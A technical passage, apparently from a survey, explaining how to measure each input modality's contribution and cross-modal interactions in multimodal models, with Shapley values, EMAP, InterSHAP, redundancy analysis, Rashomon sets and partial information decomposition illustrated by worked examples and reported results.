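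| Order of adding | A: first modality | A: second modality | B: first modality | B: second modality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, then second | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second, then first | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With $n$ modalities there are $n!$ orders. Modality $m$ joins a particular set $S$ in $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of them, because the members of $S$ can come first in any order and the remaining modalities can follow in any order. The Shapley value is therefore

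$$\phi_m = \sum_{S \subseteq M \setminus \{m\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{m\}) - v(S)\big].$$

With three modalities, the change from adding one modality to an empty input has a weight of 1/3, the changes from adding it to each of the other two alone have weights of 1/6 each, and the change from adding it to both has a weight of 1/3.

*SHAPE* cites a proof that only the Shapley value has all four of the following properties. The values add up to $v(M) - v(\varnothing)$. Two modalities that add the same amount to every combination get equal values. A modality that never changes the payout gets zero. If the payout is the sum of two others, such as the points from two tests, each modality's value is the sum of its values for those two. Even with these properties, the values don't fully describe a model, since models A and B get the same ones.

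The full calculation needs $v(S)$ for all $2^n$ combinations: four measurements for two modalities, eight for three and 1,024 for ten. Removing one modality at a time takes only $n + 1$. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* covers all eight combinations of video, sound and text by replacing the chosen inputs with material about something else, which turns 255 questions into 2,040 test items for each of its two versions. When all three inputs are wrong, some models decline to answer in up to 82% of cases, and the benchmark nearly always counts declining as correct. A Shapley value based on that accuracy would be hard to interpret, because the task changes along with the inputs.

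The values also depend on which model produces $v(S)$. Bai and colleagues use the same trained model for every combination, so their values describe how much that model relies on each modality. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) trains a separate predictor for each combination, so its values come closer to measuring how informative each modality is.

### Why the interaction belongs beside the shares

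A hospital could drop either input from model A at no cost, but dropping either from model B would reduce it to guessing. The Shapley values don't reveal this difference. The interaction does:

$$I = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

This gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 for model A and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +0.5 for model B. The interaction is negative when the two modalities together add less than the sum of their separate gains, and positive when they add more.

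With two modalities, the Shapley value and the interaction together are enough to recover both simpler scores:

$$\text{gain from } m \text{ alone} = \phi_m - \tfrac{I}{2}, \qquad \text{loss from removing } m = \phi_m + \tfrac{I}{2}.$$

Each modality in model A therefore adds 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 on its own, and removing it loses 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. In model B, each modality adds nothing on its own, and removing it loses 0.5.

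With more than two modalities, the interaction between a pair can depend on which others are present. Bai and colleagues average it over all combinations of the others, so with three modalities, the cases with and without the third each get half the weight. Some other methods halve the result so that each modality in the pair gets an equal share. They would give −0.25 for model A and +0.25 for model B, so interactions from different papers can differ by a factor of two just because of this halving.

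### Contribution and cooperation scores based on accuracy

SHAPE applies both formulas to a model's accuracy. Its contribution score is the Shapley value divided by the accuracy with all inputs, which for two modalities is

$$\text{contribution}(1) = \frac{v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)}{2\,v(\{1,2\})}.$$

Its cooperation score for two modalities is the interaction $I$. For a larger group, the analyst computes the Shapley value of the group as if it were a single modality, then subtracts the value each member would have without the other members.

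SHAPE replaces a missing modality with zeros. If every modality is missing, every example becomes the same all-zero input, so the model always gives the same answer. That answer can depend on random factors in training, such as the starting weights. SHAPE therefore sets $v(\varnothing)$ to the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer.

In the main experiment, models judge the sentiment of tweets from text and images, judge the sentiment of spoken clips from sound and transcripts, and decide whether one sentence (the premise) supports or contradicts another (the hypothesis). The last task has no images or sound, so the two sentences are treated as the modalities. Early fusion joins the inputs at the start of the network, late fusion combines them at the last step, and dynamic dense fusion exchanges information at every layer. All figures below are percentages.

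| Task and model | Accuracy | Contributions | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, early fusion | 95.01 | Image 0.52, text 64.40 | 1.04 |
| Spoken clips, early fusion | 80.22 | Sound −0.01, text 11.46 | −0.02 |
| Sentence pairs, early fusion | 82.47 | Premise 21.34, hypothesis 38.25 | 42.52 |
| Sentence pairs, late fusion | 69.77 | Premise 6.41, hypothesis 45.82 | 10.55 |
| Sentence pairs, dynamic dense fusion | 85.02 | Premise 25.61, hypothesis 35.19 | 52.06 |

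The cooperation values appear to be divided by accuracy too, although the formula in the paper omits that step.

On the sentence pairs, the more accurate models had higher cooperation scores. A model trained on the premise alone was right 33.84% of the time, about as often as guessing, because a premise gives little information about the correct label without a hypothesis to compare it with. Late fusion, which leaves little opportunity for that comparison, had the lowest cooperation score and the lowest accuracy.

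The model relies on the text of the spoken clips for all the accuracy it gains from its inputs, even though the text scores only 11.46. The score is low because always answering "positive" is right 71.04% of the time, so the inputs add only the remaining nine points of accuracy.

For the tweets, the cooperation score is exactly twice the image's contribution. By the formulas above, this happens when the image alone adds nothing, so the model must have fallen to the guessing rate of one third when zeros replaced the text. Yet a separate model trained on the images alone reached 41.95%. Either the combined model never learned to use the images, or replacing the text with zeros pushed it towards one answer regardless of the image. The scores don't show which explanation is right, and the paper says the choice of baseline values needs more thought.

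### Adding up words and image patches

In MM-SHAP, the players are pieces of text and image patches, and the payout is the model's output, such as the probability that a caption matches a picture. Parcalabescu and Frank hide text with a special mask token and hide patches by setting their pixels to zero. They then add up the absolute Shapley values $|\phi_j|$ within each modality, so the text's share is

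$$\text{text share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|}.$$

An image and caption with 40 parts have about a trillion combinations, so the method samples $2p + 1$ of them for $p$ parts, or 81 here. Sampling makes the scores for single pairs approximate, but much of the error averages out over a dataset. Scoring one pair takes two seconds with the model ALBEF and 15 with LXMERT.

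Parcalabescu and Frank tested six models, including four versions of ALBEF trained further for different purposes. In their main test, the models judged whether captions matched pictures, and the wrong captions differed from the right ones by only a word or phrase. For the right captions, the average text share was 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT and between 56.0% and 62.4% for the versions of ALBEF. The models differed in which modality they favoured, whereas earlier studies had suggested that they all favour the same one.

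The score can be computed even when a model fails its task. One version of ALBEF, which had learned to answer questions about images, accepted every randomly chosen caption as a match, and its text share for those pairs was 62.8%. But a share can depend heavily on the examples. LXMERT's text share was 35.5% when ordinary captions matched their pictures and 62.8% when they didn't, so the proportion of matching pairs in a test set could determine which modality appears dominant.

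Parcalabescu and Frank conclude from the 41.9% that LXMERT relies more on images than on text, contrary to Gat and colleagues, but the two results come from different tasks. On VQAv2, which Gat and colleagues used, MM-SHAP gives LXMERT a text share of 51.5%. Dividing each of LXMERT's two Perceptual Scores by their sum gives a text share of 56%, so the methods disagree much less when the task is the same.

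Another problem with using small parts as players is that a modality's share can depend on how many parts it is divided into. Suppose the output is 1 if the model sees a certain word and at least one of $k$ identical image patches, and 0 otherwise. If the players are the whole text and the whole image, each has a Shapley value of 0.5. If each patch is a separate player, adding the word changes the output from 0 to 1 in every order except those in which the word comes first, so its value is $k/(k+1)$. With 16 patches, the text's share is 94%. If the model instead needs the word and all 16 patches, each of the 17 parts has an equal value and the text's share is 6%.

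Parcalabescu and Frank match the number of image patches to the length of the text, so that neither modality has many more parts than the other. Most of their examples get 16 patches. Each modality's share still depends on how the evidence is spread among its parts. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) extends Shapley shares to models that recognise speech from sound and video.

### Testing whether interactions change the answers

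MM-SHAP gives each modality a share but produces no interaction term. In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, Hessel and Lee (2020) instead ask how well a model would perform without any interactions between its modalities. Their method, empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP), replaces the model's outputs with the closest ones that a sum of separate text and image scores, $f_T(t) + f_V(v)$, could produce.

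The analyst runs the model on every text in a test set paired with every image, which takes $N^2$ runs for $N$ examples. The new output for example $i$ is

$$\hat f(t_i, v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(t_i, v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(t_j, v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j, v_k).$$

Hessel and Lee illustrate this with three examples. Each row below is a text, each column is an image, and positive outputs mean "yes".

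| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.40 |
| Text 2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.63 |
| Text 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| Column average | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

For the first example, the additive output is −0.40 + 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.8, compared with −1.3 originally. For the other two, the output changes from 3.0 to 2.1 and from 0.7 to 0.5. All three answers stay the same, so these interactions affect only how strongly the model favours each answer.

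The difference between the original and additive outputs is the same interaction term as before, with a missing modality replaced by inputs from other examples. The row average is the output with only the text known, the column average is the output with only the image known, and the overall average is the output with neither known. Hessel and Lee proved that no other additive outputs come closer to the original ones, measured by squared error over all $N^2$ pairings. Most of those pairings never occur in the data, so these additive outputs may not be the closest fit to the original outputs on the real pairs.

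They first tested EMAP on tasks where interactions between modalities should matter. In one artificial task, each modality supplied a list of numbers, and the answer depended on whether multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gave a positive number. They also used VQAv2 and a similar dataset, GQA, whose designers tried to prevent models from answering with only one modality. They then tested seven tasks based on social media posts, three of which appear below. Scores are accuracies in percent, except in the last row, which uses the F1 score, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms.

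| Task | Best answer without any input | Original model | After EMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data (neural network) | 50.0 | 99.0 | 53.8 |
| VQAv2 (LXMERT) | 23.4 | 70.3 | 40.5 |
| GQA (LXMERT) | 18.1 | 60.3 | 41.0 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 66.2 | 80.9 | 80.7 |
| Popularity of Reddit posts | 50.0 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| How a tweet's text and image relate | 17.2 | 53.4 | 51.0 |

EMAP greatly reduced performance on the first three tasks. Of the seven social media tasks, performance dropped noticeably only on the last one in the table. On the other six, the original and additive versions gave the same answer in more than 95% of cases.

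Comparing two models' scores is not enough to tell whether the better one benefits from interactions between text and image. On tweet sentiment, a linear model, which can't represent interactions, reached 76.1%, and a more flexible one reached 80.9%. Little of that improvement came from interactions between text and image, since EMAP removed them and kept nearly all of it. The additive version can still use complicated patterns within the text or within the image, which the linear model can't.

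A model can have interactions that EMAP's accuracy test misses. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two yes-or-no inputs are both "yes" and 0 otherwise, all four combinations are equally common, and an output above 0.5 counts as a positive answer. The additive outputs are 0.75 when both inputs are "yes", 0.25 when one is and −0.25 when neither is. Every answer remains correct, even though the interaction adds 0.25 to the model's output when both inputs are "yes". Unchanged accuracy therefore shows only that this model doesn't need interactions to get its answers right on these data.

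It also doesn't show that the task needs no interactions. Hessel and Lee suggest that the models may have had too little training data to learn them, or may have represented the text and images too poorly. The number of model runs also limits the method, since 500 examples need 250,000 runs. For larger test sets, they recommend repeating the calculation on random samples of about 500 examples.

### Interactions as a share of the output

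Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, introduced InterSHAP, which measures how much of a model's output comes from interactions, whether or not they improve its accuracy. It works with any number of modalities and without correct answers. For each pair $i$ and $j$, the method computes $\phi_{ij}$, which is half the averaged interaction. It then subtracts a modality's interactions from its Shapley value to get its separate effect:

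$$\phi_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \ne i} \phi_{ij}.$$

The analyst averages every $\phi_{ij}$ over the dataset and takes its absolute value, $\Phi_{ij}$. The final score is

$$\text{InterSHAP} = \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} \Phi_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} \Phi_{ij}}.$$

In model B, the separate effects are 0 and the interaction parts are 0.25 each, so InterSHAP is 100%. In model A, the separate effects are 0.5 each and the interaction parts are −0.25 each, so InterSHAP is 0.5/1.5 = 33%. Because the score uses absolute values, it doesn't show that the interaction is positive in model B and negative in model A, so the signed values need to appear beside it.

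Wenderoth and colleagues tested InterSHAP on artificial data that followed an "exclusive or" rule, where the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two hidden values is 1. When one modality held both values, InterSHAP was 0.0% for the rule itself and 0.2% for a neural network trained on the data. When each modality held one value, it was 99.7% for the rule and 98.0% for the network.

When both modalities carried the same information, the network's score was 38.6%. The researchers made no prediction for this case, because a network could use either copy or both. In their breakdown, one modality raised the predicted probability by 0.27, the other by 0.03 and their interaction by 0.19. The interaction was positive, unlike in model A, so the network relied partly on seeing both copies together, even though either copy alone was enough to find the answer.

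The InterSHAP score for data that required every modality fell from 98.0% with two modalities to 88.8% with three and 64.1% with four. Wenderoth and colleagues offer two explanations. With more than two modalities, seeing two values of 1 already settles the answer, and the networks learned the larger tasks less well. They could not rule out a fault in the score, and the formula does appear to contribute, because a score based on pairs can't fully represent an effect that needs three or more inputs. If three modalities have no effect until all three are present, each pair has $\phi_{ij} = 1/4$ of the total effect and each modality has $\phi_{ii} = 1/3 - 2/4 = -1/6$. InterSHAP is then 1.5/2 = 75%, although the whole effect is an interaction. With four modalities, the same calculation gives 67%.

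In a test on medical data, networks identified four types of blood-forming cells from RNA and protein measurements. InterSHAP was 1.9% with early fusion and 0.4% with late fusion, which suggests that the inputs hardly interact. But for one rare type, which made up 97 of the 7,132 cells, the inputs raised the predicted probability by 0.52, and their interaction accounted for 0.45 of that. This effect is not visible in the dataset score because common cell types dominate the average. Wenderoth and colleagues also define a local version, which takes absolute values for each patient before averaging so that positive and negative values don't cancel.

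*MSCR* (2026) uses InterSHAP to check whether a new training method makes models combine their inputs more, and reports higher scores in all three settings tested. *Which Modality Decides?* gives the interaction a share of its own instead of splitting it between the modalities. For model B, each modality would get 0% and the interaction would get 100%.

### Which words interact with which patches

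InterSHAP gives one number for each pair of modalities. *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) computes the interaction between every word and every image patch, which can show where in an image a word has its effect. There are again too many combinations for an exact calculation, so the method samples 128 for each image. This took 70 seconds per example on a laptop, compared with 17.5 seconds for 32 samples.

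Wang and Wang summarise each example by its synergy ratio, the sum of the positive interactions divided by the sum of the absolute values of all interactions. A ratio above 0.5 means that positive interactions outweigh negative ones, but a high ratio is not a sign of a correct answer. In one example, a model correctly answered "no" when asked whether both dogs in a picture were white, with a ratio of 0.41. Wang and Wang suggest that negative interactions with the white dog suppressed misleading evidence. In another, a model gave the wrong colour for a bottle top with a ratio of 0.62, because the question interacted strongly with colourful objects elsewhere in the refrigerator.

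The average ratio was 0.515 for VQAv2 and 0.517 for questions about facial photographs of patients with rare diseases. These averages are weak evidence that the models mainly combine supporting clues, because random errors that are equally likely to be positive or negative would also give a ratio near 0.5. Among the rare diseases, the average was 0.61 for Cornelia de Lange syndrome, which has very distinctive facial features, 0.59 for Noonan syndrome and 0.54 for Angelman syndrome, whose features are less distinctive. This order fits the expectation that more distinctive features give the model more useful information, but the comparison covers only three diseases.

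### Removing a modality from one training example

All the scores so far that use a fixed model remove inputs after training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Kernel Surrogate Models for Multimodal Attribution*, ask how the finished model would have differed if one training example had lacked one of its modalities. Let $S$ record which modalities of which training examples are available, and let $L(S)$ be the test loss of a model trained on them. The influence of modality $m$ in training example $j$ is

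$$A^{(j,m)}(S) = L(S^{-(j,m)}) - L(S^{+(j,m)}),$$

where $S^{-(j,m)}$ leaves that one input out and $S^{+(j,m)}$ keeps it. If the test loss is 0.410 without a certain satellite image and 0.408 with it, the image's influence is 0.002.

Removing a modality from a test example leaves the model fixed and measures how its output for that example changes. If the modality is instead removed from a training example, the model itself changes, and the effect appears in its predictions for other examples. A satellite image could be unnecessary for predicting accidents on its own stretch of road, because the traffic figures are enough, and still help the model learn what a dangerous junction looks like. Retraining without a modality differs from both methods because it removes that modality from every example.

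Measuring each influence directly would require training a new model for every input removed. Zhang and colleagues instead draw random selections of examples and modalities and estimate the loss for each with a linear approximation around a single trained model. They then fit a surrogate, a model that takes less compute and predicts the loss from the selection alone. They assume that two selections lead to similar losses if they contain mostly the same examples and keep mostly the same modalities in the examples they share. An input's estimated influence is the difference between the surrogate's predictions with and without it.

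For models that predict traffic accidents in six US states, the surrogate's predicted losses had rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.70 with the measured losses, where 1 means a perfect ordering. A linear surrogate reached 0.24 to 0.58. The researchers then kept all the tabular data but only the 20% of satellite images with the highest estimated influence. Models trained on this selection were on average 1.5 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the best alternative selection in each state. Images with visible roads tended to have higher estimated influence than images of vegetation.

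These results support using the estimates to decide which images to keep. They are weaker evidence for the estimated influence of any single image, because the correlations compare selections that differ in many inputs, and the effect of one input could be much smaller than the surrogate's error.

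## When two modalities carry the same information

Redundancy, the information about the answer that two modalities both carry, can distort importance scores in two ways. If a model can get this information from either modality, removing one barely lowers performance, so both seem unimportant. If the model has learned to use only one of them, that one gets all the credit, even when the model learned to use it by chance.

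Two modalities can be redundant even when they look different. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) labels a test question redundant if people can find the correct option from the image alone and also from the question's wording alone. One example asks for the capital of Wyoming, with Phoenix, Baton Rouge, Honolulu and Cheyenne as the options. Anyone who knows the capital can answer from the wording, and the image points to the same option through a different cue. Modalities can also be correlated without being redundant. For example, two cameras that film the same empty corridor produce nearly identical pictures, but neither carries any information about a patient's diagnosis.

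### Falling back on the other modality

In *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) call the first effect masking. Their example is a random forest that identifies three varieties of wheat from seven kernel measurements. One is compactness, $4\pi A/P^2$, where $A$ is the kernel's area and $P$ its perimeter. Compactness on its own helps to tell the varieties apart, but its importance is close to zero because the forest also has the area and perimeter, which determine compactness exactly.

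How much masking occurs depends on the model as well as the data. Lee, Tan and colleagues (*Detect, Reject, Correct*, 2020) trained a simulated robot arm to insert a peg into a hole using colour images, depth images, a force sensor, and the arm's position and speed. During training, they repeatedly dropped one of the first three inputs and penalised the system if its internal summary of the scene differed from the one based on all three. With normal inputs, the robot succeeded in 96.7% of attempts. When the system could detect and discard a faulty sensor, the robot succeeded in 80.7% of attempts with faulty colour images, 82.0% with faulty depth images and 78.0% with faulty force readings.

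A version without the penalty succeeded in 99.3% of attempts with normal inputs, but in only 0.7% when the colour images were faulty. The loss was 16 percentage points in one system and almost 99 in the other, although the sensors carried the same information in both. The small losses in the first system show how well it works with one broken sensor, but not how well it would work with two.

In the *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, the video, sound and text originally depict the same thing. Even when two were replaced, human annotators thought a model should decline to answer in at most 4% of cases, because the remaining input was usually enough. A small drop in performance after one replacement could therefore mean that the model ignores that input, or that it uses the input but can answer from the other two.

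### Reading redundancy from a table of errors

Measuring more combinations can separate these explanations. *Loud or Silent?* does this in its simulated test with heart ultrasound, ECG and laboratory values. The model estimates ejection fraction, the percentage of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat.

| Inputs present | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Heart ultrasound (echocardiogram) | 9.7 |
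| ECG | 12.9 |
| Laboratory values | 13.4 |
| Ultrasound and ECG | about 8.3 |
| Ultrasound and laboratory values | about 8.3 |
| ECG and laboratory values | 11.3 |
| All three | about 7.5 |

The last figure follows from the marginal value of the ultrasound: removing it raises the error by 3.8 points, to 11.3.

An analyst can check two modalities for redundancy by comparing the loss from removing both with the sum of their separate losses. The separate losses for the ECG and the laboratory values are 0.9 and 0.7 points, which add up to 1.6. Removing both leaves only the ultrasound and raises the error from 7.5 to 9.7, an increase of 2.2 points. The extra 0.6 shows that each partly makes up for the absence of the other. Model A in the previous section is the extreme case, with no loss until both inputs are missing. A joint loss smaller than the sum, as in model B, would show that the model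 needs the two together.

The ECG and the laboratory values together give an error of 11.3, which is higher than the error from the ultrasound alone. The paper therefore describes the ultrasound as irreplaceable and the other two as weak and partly redundant.

The table omits the error with no inputs, so we can't tell how much the ECG and the laboratory values overlap when the ultrasound is absent. If a constant guess had an error of 20, the ECG would improve on it by 7.1 points, the laboratory values by 6.6 and the pair by 8.7, so the two would overlap heavily. If a constant guess had an error of 14, the improvements would be 1.1, 0.6 and 2.7, so the pair would improve on it by more than the two separate improvements combined. The separate improvements would add up to exactly the pair's improvement if the constant guess had an error of 12.9 + 13.4 − 11.3 = 15.0.

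An average can also hide patients whose inputs are not redundant. In a simulation with only two inputs, the ultrasound carried no information for about 18% of patients, so their predictions depended entirely on the ECG. Yet removing the ECG raised the average error by only 1.8 points, compared with 5.5 for removing the ultrasound.

For 245 real patients, the error was 10.28 with both ultrasound and ECG, 18.57 without the ultrasound and 15.13 without the ECG. These figures are weak evidence about redundancy, partly because the error with neither input is again not reported. The removal method may also have inflated the errors without one input, because the model had never seen a missing input in training and the researchers replaced each one with zeros. Without the ultrasound, the error nearly doubled, but the AUC for detecting a low ejection fraction fell only from 0.766 to 0.693. One explanation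 is that the zeros shifted many predictions up or down without changing the order of the patients much.

### Three models that agree on all real data

Redundancy can also allow models that rely on different modalities to fit the training data equally well. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be identical inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the correct answer be twice their common value. The models $x_1 + x_2$, $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ all give the correct answer for every real example.

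Shuffling $x_1$ replaces it with a value $\tilde x_1$ from another example. If a model's weight on $x_1$ is $w_1$, its prediction changes by $w_1(\tilde x_1 - x_1)$. The difference between two independent values, each with variance 1, has variance 2, so the expected squared error rises by $2w_1^2$.

| Model | Shuffle $x_1$ | Shuffle $x_2$ | Shuffle both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | 2 | 8 |
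| $2x_1$ | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| $2x_2$ | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The separate scores depend on the model, but the joint score is the same for all three models if both replacement values come from the same other example. If they come from two different examples, the errors partly cancel in $x_1 + x_2$, and that model's joint score falls to 6.

The model $3x_1 - x_2$ is also correct on all real data, and its separate scores are even more extreme, at 18 and 2. If nothing limits the weights, $x_1$ can appear arbitrarily important.

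Which of these models emerges depends on details of training. A penalty on the squares of the weights favours $x_1 + x_2$, because $1^2 + 1^2$ is smaller than $2^2 + 0^2$. A penalty on their absolute values is the same for all three models, since the total is 2 each time.

The scores also depend on how fast each weight learns. Gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, repeatedly adjusts each weight to reduce the error. If both weights start at zero but $w_1$ learns three times as fast, training ends with weights of 1.5 and 0.5. The scores are then 4.5 and 0.5, a ninefold difference between two identical inputs.

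*Adaptive Redundancy Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Refinement* (2025) describes a similar process in neural networks that learn from several modalities at once. The modality that reduces the loss fastest gains more weight in the combined prediction. This weakens the training signal for the other modality, so the network learns from it even more slowly. The combined model can be less accurate than a model trained on one modality.

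### The range of reliance across good models

Differences like these are the reason Fisher and colleagues report the lowest and highest reliance among nearly equally good models. For a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$, a class of models $\mathcal F$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, those models are

$$\mathcal R(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal F : e(f) \le e(f_{\text{ref}}) + \epsilon\},$$

where $e(f)$ is the expected loss. This is known as a Rashomon set, after a film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently.

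Model reliance divides by the original loss, so it is undefined for the three models above, whose original loss is zero. Adding unpredictable noise with a variance of 1 to the answer raises their original loss to 1. The reliance on $x_1$ is then 3 for $x_1 + x_2$, 9 for $2x_1$ and 1 for $2x_2$. Across all equally accurate models with no negative weights, the reliance on $x_1$ and the reliance on $x_2$ each range from 1 to 9.

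If the top of the range is low, no good model in the class depends much on the modality, and discarding it does little harm to performance. If the bottom is high, every good model needs it. A range from 1 to 9 means that some good models don't rely on the modality at all, while others rely on it heavily. Both inputs have ranges that start at 1, so an analyst could discard either one, but not both, because the range for the two together runs from 9 to 9.

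Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to judge whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Its formula is secret, so they trained models to predict the score from defendants' records and considered those whose loss was at most about 10% above a reference model's. Reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. Reliance on age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61.

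The reference model's reliance on race and sex was a seemingly negligible 1.09, but other good models relied on them considerably more. Even so, the range of reliance on race and sex across the set doesn't overlap with the range for age and criminal record, so age and criminal record mattered more in every model. Applying this conclusion to COMPAS requires assuming that at least one of these models relies on the inputs as much as COMPAS does.

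Finding the bottom of the range is similar to ordinary training. The analyst adds copies of the examples with $x_1$ shuffled and the correct answers unchanged, then trains on the mixture. In the example with identical inputs, this moves the weight from $x_1$ to $x_2$. Finding the top is harder, because the analyst must favour models that do badly on the shuffled copies and well on the real examples. Fisher and colleagues solved both problems for linear models and some more flexible ones, but left neural networks as an open problem.

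Training several models and comparing their scores is a practical substitute. The score of each sufficiently accurate model falls within the true range, so that range is at least as wide as the observed one. For example, Gapp and colleagues found image shares of 0.02 and 0.59 in two similarly accurate models. But agreement among retrained models is weak evidence that the range is narrow if they share a training method. Ten models trained with a penalty on squared weights would all learn $x_1 + x_2$, so the comparison should also vary the architecture and the penalty.

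The number of models can make a large difference. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranked each feature by how much worse the best decision trees became when the search couldn't use it. On a banking dataset, the ranking from the single best tree had a correlation of −0.22 with the ranking from at least 10,000 good trees, while the ranking from 100 trees had a correlation of 0.64. On a diabetes dataset, the correlation was 0.71 with one tree and 0.89 with 100. Training 100 large neural networks would usually take too much compute, and these results don't show how many would be enough.

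*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) shows that a pool of models can reveal near-duplicate features. In simulated data where the relevant features were known, the good models often used feature 599 in place of the relevant feature 600. The two had similar importance across the pool, which suggested that they were almost interchangeable. An analyst with only one model could easily have reported one feature and missed the other.

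### Scoring correlated modalities together or alone

Removing correlated modalities together takes less work than searching for other models, and it gives the same score of 8 for all three models in the example. The score measures how much a model depends on the shared information plus whatever each modality adds, but it can't show which modality the model uses. The analyst also has to decide which modalities to remove together.

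Zhou and colleagues extend this approach to score each member of a group. To score a wheat measurement, they remove all the measurements correlated with it, train one random forest with the measurement and another without it, and compare the two forests' accuracy. This substantially raised the importance of the kernel's area, its perimeter and the length of its groove. The importance of compactness rose slightly, and that of an asymmetry measure, which was correlated with nothing else, stayed the same.

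The result depends on how the measurements are grouped. In a second version, Zhou and colleagues divided them into separate groups, with the groove's length in the same group as the kernel's length but not the area and perimeter. The area and perimeter continued to mask the groove's length, so its importance did not rise. The method can also slightly overestimate a measurement's importance, because removing the correlated measurements also removes other useful information, which increases how much the remaining measurement can contribute.

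Another difficulty is that the method calculates correlation among examples with the same correct answer. If two medical tests measure the same condition with independent errors, their results are uncorrelated among patients who have the condition and among patients who don't. Both tests still carry information about the diagnosis, but the method would leave one in place while scoring the other, so some masking would remain.

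Another option is to score each modality alone. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), which concerns recommendation systems, notes that removing one modality from the full set emphasises redundancy, while testing it in isolation emphasises its standalone usefulness. If a modality is useful alone but removing it from the full set doesn't reduce performance, it must overlap with the others.

This works only if the model can use both copies. In the model $2x_1$, the input $x_2$ scores zero even when it is the only one left intact, although it contains the whole answer. Shapley values based on shuffling are 4 and 4 for $x_1 + x_2$ but 8 and 0 for $2x_1$, so they also depend on which copy the model happens to use. A new model trained on $x_2$ alone would make no errors, while a constant guess would have a squared error of 4. Training on each input separately therefore gives both a score of 4, which measures how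 informative the inputs are rather than how much the original model relies on them.

Testing an existing model with one modality is a poor substitute for training a separate model on that modality. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) compared the two approaches across 27 combinations of architecture and dataset. Models trained on all modalities and tested with one missing generally did worse than models trained without it. The average gap was 4.74 points of F1 score, but individual gaps ranged from 0.08 to 20.29. A low score for a modality on its own may therefore reflect the combined model's dependence on its usual inputs. Training a separate model on each modality avoids this problem, but it still doesn't show when modalities are useful only together.

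### Splitting information into unique, shared and joint parts

Partial information decomposition tries to measure redundancy directly. It starts from mutual information, $I(Y;X)$, the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about the answer $Y$. Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010 to split the information from two modalities into four parts, none of them negative: shared information $R$, unique information $U_1$ and $U_2$, and joint information $S$, which is available only from both modalities together. The parts satisfy

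$$I(Y;X_1,X_2) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S,$$
$$I(Y;X_1) = R + U_1, \qquad I(Y;X_2) = R + U_2.$$

In the following tasks, every input and answer is either "yes" or "no". Each input is "yes" half the time, and the inputs are independent unless one is a copy of another.

| Task | $I(Y;X_1)$ | $I(Y;X_2)$ | $I(Y;X_1,X_2)$ | Shared | Unique to each | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs are copies of the answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
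| The answer is a copy of $X_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| "Yes" if exactly one input is "yes" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| "Yes" if both inputs are "yes" | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0 to 0.31 | 0 to 0.31 | 0.19 to 0.50 |

The equations settle the first three tasks but not the last. *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025) points out that there are only three equations for four unknowns. Solving them requires a separate definition of one of the unknowns, and the survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) lists several competing definitions that give different results.

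The interaction from the previous section doesn't resolve the ambiguity. If the behaviour is mutual information, the interaction equals $S - R$, which is 0.19 in the last task under every definition. An interaction of zero could therefore mean no shared or joint information, or equal amounts of both.

*Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* uses a common definition of unique information, which fixes each modality's relationship to the answer but lets the relationship between the two modalities vary. The unique information in $X_1$ is the least that $X_1$ could add to $X_2$ under any such relationship. In the task where both inputs must be "yes", one permitted relationship makes the inputs always equal, so neither adds anything to the other. The unique parts are therefore zero, the shared part is 0.31 and the joint part is 0.50.

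To apply this to a trained model, the paper sorts the model's text, image and output embeddings separately into a limited number of clusters, then estimates the four parts from how often the clusters occur together. This doesn't require removing a modality or knowing the correct answers to the model's inputs.

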